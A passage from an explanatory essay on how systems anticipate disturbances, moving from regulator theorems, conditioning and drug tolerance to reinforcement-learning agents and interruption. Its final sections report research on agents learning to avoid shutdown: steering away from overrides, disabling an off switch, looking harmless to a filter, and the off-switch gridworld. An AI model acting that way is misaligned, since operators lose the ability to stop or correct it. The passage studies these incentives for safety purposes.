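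The same construction works for any good regulator. The observer lists, for each state of the agent, the environmental states that can occur with it inside the closed group, and that list is the belief. Virgo and colleagues proved that these beliefs always update consistently and always imply that the goal is being met. Conversely, any agent with such beliefs about its actual environment is a good regulator. The theorem covers agents that see only part of their environment and agents that regulate something inside themselves, such as body temperature, and in both cases the model is of the environment.

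Because of this generality, some of the models are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer can attribute only one belief to it, that the situation is fine and will stay fine. This belief never changes, whatever happens to the door. At the other extreme, Virgo and colleagues imagine a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects. The beliefs attributed to the detective would closely follow the evidence. Virgo and colleagues do not yet have a way to measure how trivial a model is.

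The observer also decides where the agent ends, what its goal is and which closed group of states to use. Two observers may therefore attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat without either being wrong. The theorem applies to deterministic systems in discrete time, and extending it to random ones isn't straightforward. Even a doorstop has a model in this sense, so knowing only that an agent has one gives an operator no reason to expect it to act before a disturbance.

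### Regulation as compression

Ruffini defines a regulator's success by how simple it makes the record of what it regulates. A short computer program can print a list of 1,000 room temperatures that are all 20 °C, while an irregular list may need a program almost as long as the list. Δ is the number of bits by which a regulator shortens the shortest possible program for the record. Ruffini says that a regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator's program makes the world's program shorter to describe, and the number of bits saved is the information that the two programs share.

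Ruffini considers all the pairs of world and regulator that could have produced the record, and treats pairs with shorter programs as more probable. The probability that a pair shares at least k bits fewer than Δ is then at most

C × 2^(−k)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the particular world or regulator. For a shortfall of 10 bits, the limit is C/1,024. A large and sustained improvement is therefore evidence that the regulator shares information with the world it regulates.

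This is a statement about probabilities, so a particular regulator may be an exception. Suppose a complicated factory has an off switch, and the regulator is a one-line program that keeps it off. The record is a list of zeros, so Δ may be very large, but a one-line program can't share much information with anything. Under Ruffini's theorem, such a pair is an improbable but possible explanation of the record. No algorithm can calculate the length of the shortest program in every case, so in practice a researcher would have to estimate Δ with compression software. As with entropy, a simple record isn't necessarily a good one.

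### Agents that pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues set a much higher standard for what counts as a model. It must give the probability of each next state after each action, with a known limit on the error. An agent could use such a model to plan.

They consider an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and at least two actions. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes, and some sequence of actions can take the agent from any state to any other. A goal may be to reach a state at the next step or eventually, and goals can be combined in sequence or as alternatives. In their example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the largest number of sub-goals that the agent may have to achieve one after another.

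The agent must be competent but need not be perfect. Its failure rate d (δ in the paper) is the largest proportion by which its chance of achieving a goal may fall below that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time and d is 0.1, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The condition applies to every goal up to depth n, although the proof uses only n of them.

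Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can then calculate every transition probability from the agent's policy alone. If the true probability is P, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) ).

The observer does this by giving the agent a choice between incompatible sub-goals and watching which one it pursues. For example, a robot might have a lever that sometimes jams. Its goal is to get either at most 3 jams in 100 pulls or more than 3, and its first action commits it to one of these. A competent robot will usually commit to the more likely one. The observer varies the threshold of 3 to find where the robot's choice switches, which gives an estimate of how often the lever jams. The thresholds have the same function as the frost supplier's prices, since a policy that chooses well at every threshold has to contain the probability of a jam in some form.

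The table shows the limit on the error when d is 0.1, and how deep the goals must be for that limit to fall to a tenth of the probability.

| True probability P | Error limit at n = 101 | Error limit at n = 10,001 | Depth for 10% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.0075 | about 220 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.0045 | about 2,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.0015 | about 22,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.0047 | 0.00047 | about 220,000 |

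If an event has a probability of 1%, an agent that handles goals of depth 101 may contain an estimate that is wrong by 1.5 percentage points, more than the probability itself, so its policy could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. At a depth of 10,001, the estimate must lie between about 0.85% and 1.15%.

Greater goal depth can compensate for frequent failure. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must handle goals about nine times as deep as an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 to have the same limit on its error. For agents that almost never fail, the error shrinks faster with goal depth than the formula implies.

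Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about its model. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. This error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The theorem's conditions are therefore stricter than they need to be, at least in a small environment that the agent can fully observe.

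Richens and colleagues proved that a myopic agent, by contrast, can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next state even if its policy implies no limit on any transition probability. For example, if one lever opens a door more often than another, the agent pulls the better lever whether the chances are 90% and 10% or 2% and 1%. Such an agent may still contain a model, but its success is not evidence that it does.

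They conclude that an agent can't learn to handle a wide range of long tasks without also learning a world model. This is true in their sense of "world model", which is about information. The long table from the first section, which pairs each observation with an action, would also count as a world model if it covered enough goals and its entries were good enough. The probabilities would be spread over thousands of entries, and the table would never calculate a prediction.

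### Interruption and shutdown

The theorem doesn't cover permanent shutdown, because its proof requires a route from every state to every other, and no action leads back from a permanent stop. An observer can ask a robot to choose between few and many jams in 100 pulls, but not between few and many permanent shutdowns in one run. An agent may still have information about its shutdown, from training or from a notice it has read, but its competence at other tasks doesn't prove this.

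A pause, however, can be an ordinary state of the environment if the agent is always restarted, and the theorem then applies as long as its other conditions hold. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of being paused whenever it enters a certain corridor. According to the table, even a robot that handles goals of depth 101 need not encode this risk, but one that handles goals of depth 10,001 must encode it quite accurately. So if an agent is rarely interrupted, its policy may take no account of interruptions, though this becomes less likely as the agent gets better at long tasks.

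Even an accurate model may have no role in how the agent responds to a pause. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that they prove the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it in any particular way, such as for planning. The robot's policy may contain the 1% risk because that figure affects which corridor is faster, even if nothing in the robot tends to prevent the pause. Changing the prediction, as in the test on the reservoir computer, could show whether the agent uses it.

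Some disturbances change the rules of the environment instead of moving the agent from one state to another. A worn motor, for example, makes every later action less effective. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues compare their own theorem with this one. Adapting to such changes takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. If two quantities always change together, an agent may not need to know which one causes the other until a fault affects one of them.

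### What an agent must remember

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees everything relevant, but agents often have to prepare for disturbances they cannot see. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider agents that have to infer a hidden condition from what they have seen.

Suppose a delivery robot passes a sign which tells it whether cleaners have closed the left or the right corridor that day. Ten steps later it comes to a junction that looks the same on both kinds of day. If its memory were also the same, it would have to choose in the same way on both, and it would often be wrong on one of them. Yamin and colleagues turned this into a limit on how similar the memories can be. Their measure of difference runs from 0, when the memories have the same distribution on both kinds of day, to 1, when they never coincide. The difference must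 be at least

1 − 2e / (r γ^t g)

where e is how far the robot's expected total reward falls short of the best possible, r is the smallest probability that a nearly optimal robot reaches the junction, γ is the discount factor, t is the time of arrival, and g is the loss from a wrong turn. (If the robot arrives at different times on the two kinds of day, the formula has a separate term for each.)

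If e is 1, r is 0.9, γ is 0.99, t is 10 and g is 10, the difference is at least 0.75. If both kinds of day were equally common, someone who could read only the robot's memory at the junction could then correctly identify the closed corridor at least 88% of the time. But if the robot's total could fall short by about 4.1 or more, the theorem wouldn't guarantee any difference.

One bit of memory that makes the robot turn left is enough, and it doesn't have to include anything about cleaners or signs. Yamin and colleagues show that an observer can recover what each action would lead to only if the memory also contains enough information to estimate how well the agent could do at a set of extra goals that test such predictions. If one action works under both conditions, the agent doesn't need to remember the warning.

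### Anticipation by coupling

In the previous section, a system y ran ahead of a system x by correcting itself against its own past. The physicist Henning Voss, who proposed this effect, also described another arrangement, which *Anticipated synchronization* explains. Here x depends on its own past, and y receives the present value of x where x would use an old one. In discrete steps, an example is

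x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + g(x(t−3))

y(t+1) = 0.5 y(t) + g(x(t))

where g can be any function. If y(t) equals x(t+3), then y(t+1) equals x(t+4), so y stays three steps ahead. If y starts with the wrong value, its error halves at each step until the lead is restored.

Preview explains the lead. The present value of x affects y at once, but it affects x itself, through g, only after three steps. So y receives information about a cause whose effect on x is still to come, as the last enzyme in the chain did. If someone suddenly knocks x off course, y can anticipate the delayed effects but not the knock itself.

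*Anticipated synchronization* presents the arrangement from the previous section as better for prediction because the delay is only in y. An engineer can choose the delay without changing x and, in principle, apply the method to any dynamical system.

Researchers disagree about whether y contains a model. Stepp and Turvey (2010) discuss anticipation from the point of view of scientists who reject internal representations as an explanation of behaviour. Stepp (2012), in *Emergence of Anticipation at Multiple Time Scales*, treats the effect as reactive behaviour that needs no internal model, and suggests it might explain why organisms in all five kingdoms of life, including bacteria and plants, show some anticipation. *Delayed feedback embedded in perception-action coordination cycles results in anticipation behavior* also objects that theories based on internal models can't explain anticipation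 in lasers and electronic circuits, which make no inferences.

However, y is a perfect model of x under the definition that Baltieri and colleagues use, once y has settled into its lead, because each state of y then corresponds to a state of x and both change in step. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a model has to be a separate part that the system consults. Lasers can anticipate without such a part, but this isn't evidence that brains or AI agents work without one.

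Coupled systems can also respond early to an outside disturbance if it reaches both of them. *Dynamical mechanism of anticipating synchronization in excitable systems* analyses pairs of systems that produce a pulse when a disturbance pushes them past a threshold, much as nerve cells do. Both systems receive the same disturbance, but the coupling lowers the second system's threshold, so a weaker push sets it off and it produces its pulse first.

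## How does a system that only reacts come to act in advance?

A reactive system can learn to act in advance if some signal regularly comes before a disturbance. It learns to respond to the signal, so its response starts before the disturbance arrives. Psychologists have studied this change in the human eyelid and in the body's defences against drugs, and engineers have developed algorithms that produce it in machines. In each case, the system experiences the disturbance and uses the resulting error to adjust its next response. It can't learn this way from a disturbance that destroys it, so preparation for such an event has to come from another source.

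### Eyeblink conditioning

A puff of air on the eye makes a person blink. This reflex is a form of feedback, because the lid closes only after the air has touched the eye. In eyeblink conditioning, an experimenter plays a tone shortly before each puff. The tone has no effect at first, but after some repetitions the person blinks in response to it. As *The perceptual consequences and neurophysiology of eye blinks* explains, the blink moves earlier, so that the lid is closed during the puff. The learned blink closes the lid about a tenth as fast as the reflex does, so it has to begin well before the air arrives.

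*A Longer Interstimulus Interval Yields Better Learning in Adults and Young Adolescents* (Kjell, Löwgren and Rasmussen, 2018) measured the timing of learned blinks in 45 adults and 61 adolescents by tracking a small magnet attached to each person's eyelid while they watched a film. The puff came 300 milliseconds after the tone began for some participants and 500 milliseconds after it began for others. The table gives the average timings, measured from the start of the tone, and how often participants produced a learned blink in trials 71 to 80.

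| Group | Puff due | Blink starts | Blink peaks | Trials with a learned blink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 300 ms | 204 ms | 299 ms | 40% |
| Adults | 500 ms | 317 ms | 456 ms | 59% |
| Adolescents | 300 ms | 219 ms | 313 ms | 25% |
| Adolescents | 500 ms | 337 ms | 424 ms | 61% |

Adults who trained with the longer interval started to blink 113 milliseconds later than those who trained with the shorter one, so they had learned both that the puff would come and when. The experimenters measured these timings on trials in which they played the tone but left out the puff, so the tone and what people had learned about it must have caused the blinks.

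Even in the best group, people failed to blink in advance on about four trials in ten. The reflex still worked on those trials, so the learned response added to feedback rather than replacing it.

This learning doesn't require deliberate thought. Kjell and colleagues cite experiments in which animals without a telencephalon, the part of the brain that includes the cerebral cortex, still learned to blink at a signal. Removing the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, eliminated the learned blink. *Training on multiple days results in better learning in embedded eyeblink conditioning* describes how the cerebellum produces this blink. Signals from the tone and the puff reach the cerebellum along different nerve fibres. Purkinje cells normally inhibit cells deeper in the cerebellum, but with training they learn to pause after the tone. During the pause,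 the deeper cells can trigger the blink.

### Tolerance to drugs

The body also learns to act in advance against drugs. Heroin slows breathing, and the body responds with changes that counteract this. *The heroin overdose mystery* (Siegel, 2016) distinguishes two forms of the resulting tolerance. Acute tolerance develops during a single dose, as the body reacts to the drug's early effects, and without it a person wouldn't survive the first dose. Chronic tolerance builds up over many doses, partly because the surroundings where a person usually takes the drug start to trigger the counteracting changes before the drug takes effect.

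If this is right, a dose that a regular user can normally survive should be more dangerous in a place the user doesn't associate with the drug. *Heroin "Overdose" Death* (Siegel, Hinson and colleagues, 1982) tested this on rats. The full design is in the text of the article in FromThePage's *Pages That Need Review*. Rats received 15 injections of heroin, one every other day, with the dose rising from 1 to 8 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. On the days between, they received a harmless sugar solution in a different room. The two rooms were swapped for half the experiment, so that differences between the rooms themselves would not bias the results. The final dose was 15 milligrams per kilogram, which each rat received either in its usual heroin room or in the room where it had received only sugar solution. A control group had never had heroin before.

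| Rats | Number | Died after the large dose |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced, usual heroin room | 37 | 32.4% |
| Experienced, other room | 42 | 64.3% |
| No previous heroin | 28 | 96.4% |

The experienced rats had all received the same drug in the same doses, yet twice as many died in the other room. They were familiar with this room too, so new surroundings can't explain the difference. The same pattern appeared in all six repetitions.

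Experience still gave some protection in the wrong room, where mortality was 32 percentage points lower than in the control group. In the usual room, mortality was another 32 points lower, so about half of the protection depended on the room. The other half may have come from bodily changes that need no cue, or from cues that both rooms shared, such as the injection itself.

The rats that died did so about three minutes after the injection began, so feedback had little time to work. Placebo tests give more direct evidence than mortality figures that a response begins before the drug takes effect. In these tests, an experienced animal receives a harmless injection in the place where it usually receives the drug, and its body often changes in the direction opposite to the drug's effect.

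Siegel describes a heroin user in Budapest who died in 1999 after taking about the same dose as the day before. He usually injected at home with his wife, but this time he was alone in a public toilet. Most of the overdoses that survivors described in interviews in Newark and Barcelona had also happened in unfamiliar places. These reports rely on recollections rather than experiments, so the rat study is better evidence that the surroundings matter. It also shows a weakness of learned feedforward, because the advance response doesn't occur without the cue, even when the disturbance is the same.

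### Feedback-error learning

Machines can make the same change. To act in advance, a controller needs a model that calculates the command that would produce a desired result. *From internal models toward metacognitive AI* (Kawato and Cortese, 2021) calls this an inverse model. It is hard to learn because nobody supplies the correct commands as examples. A person who reaches for a cup and misses can see how far the hand was from it, but can't see which muscle commands would have been right.

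Mitsuo Kawato and colleagues proposed a solution called feedback-error learning. A feedback controller already turns errors into commands, so its command can serve as an estimate of what the feedforward command lacked. *Tutorial Review of Bio-Inspired Approaches to Robotic Manipulation for Space Debris Salvage* describes how the two commands add up to the total action and how the feedback command also trains the feedforward model.

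The heated room from the earlier sections needs only one adjustable number. Its deviation follows x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + u(t) + d(t), and feedback supplies −0.5x. Every morning a cleaner unlocks the front door with a key card and then opens the window for one ten-minute step, which takes away 2 degrees. The controller receives a signal from the card in time to add w units of heat during that step. The drop is therefore 2 − w degrees, and the feedback command in the next step is half of that. The learning rule is

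new w = old w + η × (feedback command after the window was open)

where η, the learning rate, sets how much the controller changes after each morning. With η = 1, starting from no feedforward at all, the results are:

| Morning | Heat added in advance, w | Deviation | Feedback command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.75 | −0.25 | 0.125 |
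| 5 | 1.875 | −0.125 | 0.063 |

On the first morning, the controller only reacts. By the fifth, it supplies 94% of the necessary heat before any error occurs, and feedback supplies only the rest. The controller has no built-in information about windows or how much heat escapes when one is open.

Each morning the error is 1 − η/2 times as large as on the morning before. With η = 2 the controller would be exactly right after one cold morning, and with η above 4 the errors would grow. A high rate is also risky when mornings differ, because the controller then adapts fully to the most recent one. If the cleaner opened the window half as wide one day and returned to the usual width the next, a controller with η = 2 would supply only half the heat needed on the second day.

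Kawato and Cortese report that other researchers have proved that feedback-error learning is stable and converges, and have used it in robots. Recordings from Purkinje cells in monkeys following a moving image with their eyes also support the idea that the cerebellum learns inverse models this way.

*How the credit assignment problems in motor control could be solved* proposes a different arrangement, in which the cerebellum learns to predict the controller's own commands. Whenever the sensory error increases, the cerebellum associates the preceding context with the command that the controller then gives. When that context recurs, it can trigger the command early. Such a system needs to predict only its own reaction, which may require much less information than predicting the world.

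### Sequence learning

Bernd Porr and Florentin Wörgötter developed a related method for robots, called sequence learning. Consider a robot that has a bumper and a distance sensor. At first it has only a reflex, which is to turn away when the bumper hits a wall. The distance sensor always detects the wall slightly earlier, but its signal has no effect yet. In one version of the method, the strength w of the connection from the distance sensor to the turning response changes by

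change in w = μ × (trace of the early signal) × (rate of change of the reflex signal)

where μ is a small learning rate. The trace is a fading record of the distance signal, which lets the two signals overlap although one comes first.

Suppose μ is 0.4, the trace has faded to 0.5 by the time of the collision, and the reflex signal then jumps from 0 to 1. Each collision adds 0.2 to w. If w must reach 0.8 for the robot to turn in time, the robot collides four times and then avoids further collisions. From then on the bumper signal stays at zero, so w stops changing. The early signal now triggers the turn, but the reflex remains available if the distance sensor fails.

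If the trace had faded to 0.1 instead, the robot would need 20 collisions, so in this model it learns slowly from a signal that comes too early. Eyeblink conditioning also gets worse with long intervals. In the experiments that Kjell and colleagues review, learning was weaker when the tone came more than a second before the puff, and there was none when it came less than 100 milliseconds before.

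Successful avoidance can make a learned response hard to correct. If the cleaner stops opening the window, the heated room becomes too warm after the card signal, so the feedback command turns negative and w falls again. The robot gets no such correction if someone removes the wall but something else still triggers the distance sensor at that spot. It keeps turning away, so the bumper registers no contact and w stays at 0.8. The robot would have to drive on occasionally to detect that the turn was unnecessary.

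### Iterative learning control

Some disturbances follow the same course every time, as when a factory robot repeats one movement all day. Engineers can then use iterative learning control, which stores a whole schedule of actions and corrects it after each repetition. A simple version of the rule is

new u(t) = old u(t) + L × (error at step t+1 in the last repetition)

where L is the learning rate and the error is the set point minus the measured value. Suppose the cleaner now leaves the window open for three steps each morning, starting at eight o'clock. The room is on target at eight, and there is no feedback controller and no key card. With L = 1, the schedule develops as follows:

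| Morning | Heating in the three steps | Deviation after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | −2, −3.6, −4.88 |
| 2 | 2, 3.6, 4.88 | 0, 1.6, 4.16 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 0.72 | 0, 0, −1.28 |
| 4 | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |

The room gets too warm on the second morning because the rule corrects the whole error at each step, even though part of that error carried over from the step before. Once the early steps are right, the later ones can settle. A smaller L would reduce the overheating but take more mornings to settle.

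Unlike feedback, iterative learning control can prevent even the drop in the first step. At eight o'clock it already has yesterday's reading from ten past eight, which is as good as today's if the two days are the same. It uses the clock as its warning instead of the key card. If the cleaner comes ten minutes late, however, the schedule makes the room 2 degrees too warm and then stops heating while the window is still open.

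People also use the error from one attempt to correct the next. *Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework* represents the fastest part of this correction as the last trial's visual error multiplied by a fixed gain. This part alone would leave a permanent error, as proportional feedback does in the room, so the model also includes slower components. Iterative learning control avoids the permanent error by adding each correction to the stored schedule, much as integral action adds up errors over time.

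### What the learner needs

All these methods need a precursor, and its usefulness depends on how reliable it is. Suppose the cleaner uses the card every morning but opens the window only 80% of the time. Under feedback-error learning, w then varies around an average of 1.6, which is 80% of the exact correction. The room is on average 0.4 degrees too cold when the window has been open and 1.6 degrees too warm when it hasn't. With the warning from the earlier example, which was right 15.4% of the time, w would average only 0.31. The rule settles on an average correction even if one kind of error is far more serious than the other.

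The timing of the precursor matters too. *Heterogeneous encoding of temporal stimuli in the cerebellar cortex* describes mice that received a flash of light before an air puff. For some mice the puff always came 350 milliseconds later. For others the interval varied between 200 and 500 milliseconds, so no single blink time suited every trial. Both groups learned to close their eyes before the puff, but their eyelid responses differed.

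Learning also usually takes repetition, though how much varies widely. Kjell and colleagues found that most people reached their final rate of learned blinks within 10 to 20 trials. *Accessible and reliable neurometric testing in humans using a smartphone platform* used a burst of noise and a flash of the screen instead of an air puff, and the rate rose from 5% to 59% over six sessions of 50 trials. Some animals learn to avoid a poisonous food after one bad experience. Kawato and Cortese point out that telling two stimuli apart is much simpler than learning an internal model, which has to capture how part of the world changes. A single region of the cerebellum may have a billion adjustable connections, and if each needed its own example at one per second, learning would take more than 30 years. Animals learn new movements within a few hundred trials, so they must have ways to make the problem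 smaller.

Finally, the learner has to survive its errors. In the heroin experiment, doses of 1 to 8 milligrams produced errors that the rats could survive, and their bodies learned from them. If training had started at 15 milligrams, about 27 of every 28 rats would have died on the first trial. A working feedback response makes this learning possible by keeping early errors small enough to survive. The blink reflex protects the eye, acute tolerance protects the drug user, and the thermostat protects the room until the advance response develops.

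### Learning about irreversible events

An irreversible disturbance ends this process the first time it occurs. Once a cat has killed a mouse, the mouse can't learn to connect the cat's smell with being killed. A living mouse has never experienced its own death, whether the risk is large or small.

Selection across many individuals can produce behavior that prevents a fatal attack, even though no individual can learn from one. Suppose 1% of mice inherit a tendency to hide at the smell of a cat. Of these, 90% survive long enough to breed, compared with 60% of the others. If the two groups have equally large litters and offspring inherit the tendency, the ratio of hiders to non-hiders grows by half in each generation. After 12 generations, 57% of the mice hide, and after 23 about 99% do. Kawato and Cortese conclude that foals' ability to stand up immediately after birth must also come largely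 from their genes.

Rosen's theory covers this kind of anticipation because it concerns what a predictive model does "irrespective of how the model is generated". Rosen discusses natural selection and learning in the same chapter of *Anticipatory Systems*, along with selection within a system's own subsystems. *Know Thyself*, an essay that develops the same ideas, relates adaptation to anticipation. An organism that can predict recurring patterns in its environment can avoid the harmful ones and take advantage of the helpful ones. Over many cycles, organisms evolve to fit the normal pattern of their native environment.

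Dodig-Crnkovic (2026) argues in *Anticipation, memory, and top-down causation in living systems* that the model in Rosen's theory is simply the system's organised memory, which may be genetic as well as neural. On this reading, the mouse's model of cats is in its genes. The immune system uses selection among cells within one body, so the animal survives even though many cells are lost. The immune cells that recognise an infection multiply, and some remain as memory cells that respond faster the next time.

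Selection works only if the danger recurs, some individuals survive it, and individuals differ in some way that they pass on. Hiding must also save more mice than it kills. If cats killed only 1% of the mice that didn't hide, while hiding starved 2% of those that did, the tendency to hide would slowly disappear. A tendency that evolved in one place may also be useless elsewhere, as with the garden flowers in western New York that keep blooming until the frost kills them.

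Training an AI agent can work in a similar way, because training continues after a permanent shutdown ends a single run. If a fatal event happens in one run in 1,000, a single run will probably not include it, but 3,000 runs have a 95% chance of including it at least once. One occurrence may still not be enough to identify a reliable precursor. Whether training then produces a policy that avoids the event depends on how the algorithm scores runs that end early.

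An individual can learn from near misses. Yeast cells that have survived a mild stress resist a severe one better, and Dodig-Crnkovic notes that this resistance lasts for several generations even without the original stress. The rats' tolerance of smaller doses also extended to one that would otherwise have killed almost all of them. But a near miss helps only if it resembles the fatal event in the right way, so a person who has often slipped on a pavement may have learned little about cliffs.

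A near miss can also indicate how close the limit is. In the earlier section's example, a deviation doubles at each step and the controller can subtract at most 5, so it can remove any deviation below 5. It needs one step to remove a deviation of 2, three steps for 4, six for 4.9 and nine for 4.99. At 5 it can only hold the deviation steady, and above 5 the deviation grows without bound. Because recovery slows near the limit, a learner that recorded its recovery times could infer that it was approaching the limit without ever passing it.

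The remaining source is a model built from other information. The reservoir computer in Rosen's scheme can predict a flood at a dam that has never overflowed, because its equations come from how water behaves at ordinary levels. An animal might similarly learn about a predator by watching it catch another animal. AI models trained on human text can learn about deaths, disasters and machines being switched off without experiencing them, because people have written about them at length.

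A model of this kind is difficult to correct. A learner can test some parts safely, for instance by checking how fast the reservoir rises in a normal storm, but can't test the prediction of disaster without risking the disaster. A learner that always stays away will never find out if the model exaggerates the danger, and if the model underestimates it, a learner may get no useful warning before an event it can't survive.

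## Do reinforcement-learning agents learn to avoid interruption?

Some reinforcement-learning agents learn to avoid interruption and others don't, even when they train on the same task with the same reward. The difference depends mainly on how the training algorithm counts an interruption when estimating the value of earlier actions. It also depends on whether interruptions happen during training, and on whether the agent loses less reward by avoiding an interruption than by being interrupted. Most of the evidence comes from proofs about simple algorithms and from experiments in very small grids.

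### Two ways to value an action

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms keep a table of action values. Q(s, a) is an estimate of the total discounted reward that the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and then carries on. After each step, the algorithm moves one estimate towards a target:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × (target − old Q(s, a))

where α is the learning rate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value, and occasionally a random one in order to explore.

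Q-learning and Sarsa both work this way and differ only in the target. If r is the reward the agent has just received, γ the discount factor and s′ the next state, the targets are

Q-learning: r + γ × (highest value of any action in s′)

Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the action that actually follows in s′)

The distinction normally matters little, because the agent nearly always takes the action with the highest value, but it matters a great deal when someone overrides the agent. Suppose a robot loses 1 point by stepping into a corridor. Continuing from there is worth 40 points, but half the time an operator holds the robot in the corridor, which is worth −90. Without discounting, Sarsa's value for entering the corridor settles at −1 + (40 − 90)/2, or −26. Q-learning's value settles at −1 + 40, or 39, because continuing is still the best action in the corridor, even though the robot often can't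 take it.

### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, June 2016) formally defines an agent that people can interrupt without teaching it to resist. In its example, a robot can sort boxes in a warehouse or get a larger reward by going outside to fetch them. It rains half the time, and an operator then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot treats these shutdowns as part of its job, it has a reason to stay indoors and sort boxes, even though nobody meant to change its task.

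They avoid this by treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour rather than an event in its environment. A rule determines when to interrupt, and a replacement policy then chooses the actions, such as stopping the robot or backing it away from a cliff. When the rule's condition is met, the interruption takes effect with probability θ. This probability has to start below 1, because a robot that people always interrupt at the same spot can't learn what lies beyond it, and then rise towards 1 so that people can reliably stop the robot.

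An agent is safely interruptible if, for every such rule and replacement policy, some schedule of θ rising to 1 lets the agent's own policy approach the best policy for a world without interruptions. The agent learns from a history full of interruptions but eventually acts as if there will never be another. The definition rules out both seeking and avoiding interruptions.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning meets this definition if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and some standard conditions hold. They showed that Sarsa does not, using a counterexample with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, one action gives a reward of 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is. The other gives a reward of 1 and leads to the second state, where the agent can get 1 again unless an interruption forces it to take an action with no reward. Without interruptions,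 leaving the first state has a total value of 2, compared with 1.8 for staying. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, the value of leaving falls to 1.75 or less. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in the first state, where it isn't interrupted, while Q-learning still learns to leave.

A small change makes Sarsa safe to interrupt. When someone overrides the agent, the algorithm updates its table using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced action. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. This agent is far more capable than Q-learning, so intelligence alone doesn't make an agent resist interruption.

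These results hold in the limit, which may be a long way off. One schedule that satisfies the proof is θ = 1 − c/log t after t steps. If c is 1, about 7% of interruptions still fail after a million steps, and reducing that to 1% takes about 10^43 steps. Another schedule, based on the number of visits to each state, reaches a 1% failure rate after 10,000 visits. A smaller c makes interruption reliable sooner but slows learning about what lies beyond the point of interruption. Riedl and Harrison (2017) object in *Enter the Matrix* that designers have to find a suitable schedule by trial and error.

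The definition also excludes some useful anticipation. If a robot shuts down every night at 2 a.m., its operators would want it to finish or save its work beforehand without resisting the shutdown. An agent that acts as if it will never be interrupted can't prepare this way. Orseau and Armstrong think scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### The action chosen and the action carried out

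Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this analysis to many more kinds of override and algorithm. They add to the usual description of a reinforcement-learning task a function that gives the probability of each action being carried out, given the state and the agent's policy. They distinguish the agent's virtual policy, which it learns, from its empirical policy, which describes the actions actually carried out. An operator, a safety filter or a worn motor can make the two differ. Because the function can depend on the whole policy, the framework also covers a supervisor who checks how an agent would behave in other states before letting it act.

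An agent can reduce overrides in two ways. It can steer towards states where they are less common, for example by hiding or by disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call this tendency an adversarial state incentive. The agent can also change its policy to trigger fewer overrides in its current state, for example by picking actions that a filter allows or by looking harmless on inspection. They call this an adversarial policy incentive, and cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter on its actions.

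Whether an agent acquires either incentive depends on the objective that its training algorithm pursues. Without overrides, the objectives they studied all lead to the same optimal policies. With overrides, the policies differ:

- Bellman optimality, the objective behind Q-learning, values each action on the assumption that the best available action will follow. The override function doesn't appear in its equations, so the solution is the best policy for the same environment without overrides.
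- The virtual policy value assumes that the next action will come from the agent's own policy, even if something else was carried out. It has the same solution. The safe version of Sarsa, which Langlois and Everitt call Virtual Sarsa, pursues this objective.
- The empirical policy value uses the next action that was carried out, as ordinary Sarsa does. It takes account of later overrides but assumes that the agent's present choice will go through.
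- Direct reward maximisation compares whole policies by the total reward they actually collect. Its solution is the best policy for the environment with the overrides included.

| Objective | Algorithm tested | Can steer away from overrides | Can adapt its policy to avoid triggering them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
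| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Direct reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |

(Evolution strategies try many random variations of a policy and move towards the ones that score best.)

Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to these solutions if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Empirical Sarsa converges only if a solution exists, and sometimes none does. In their counterexample, an override occurs only if the policy chooses a certain action every time. That action looks best exactly when the policy doesn't always choose it, so no policy is consistent with its own values.

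The last two objectives can produce feedforward against interruption, meaning that the agent acts before the override would take effect. An agent trained on the first two has no reason to do this. After an override, it observes where it is and continues from there, which is ordinary feedback. The feedforward develops much as the learned blink does in eyeblink conditioning. Interruptions lower the reward in early runs, and training moves the agent's response to an earlier point. The agent's position then serves as the cue, and the agent doesn't need a model of the operator. But if the cue is the same in every run, the agent is responding to the average risk of interruption, not to a warning that one is coming this time.

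### The off-switch grid

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of this behaviour. A robot crosses a warehouse through a narrow corridor to reach a goal. When it enters one cell of the corridor, an interruption has a 50% chance of holding it there until the run ends. The robot earns 50 points at the goal and loses 1 point per step, and a run lasts at most 100 steps. It can disable the interruption by taking a longer route over a button.

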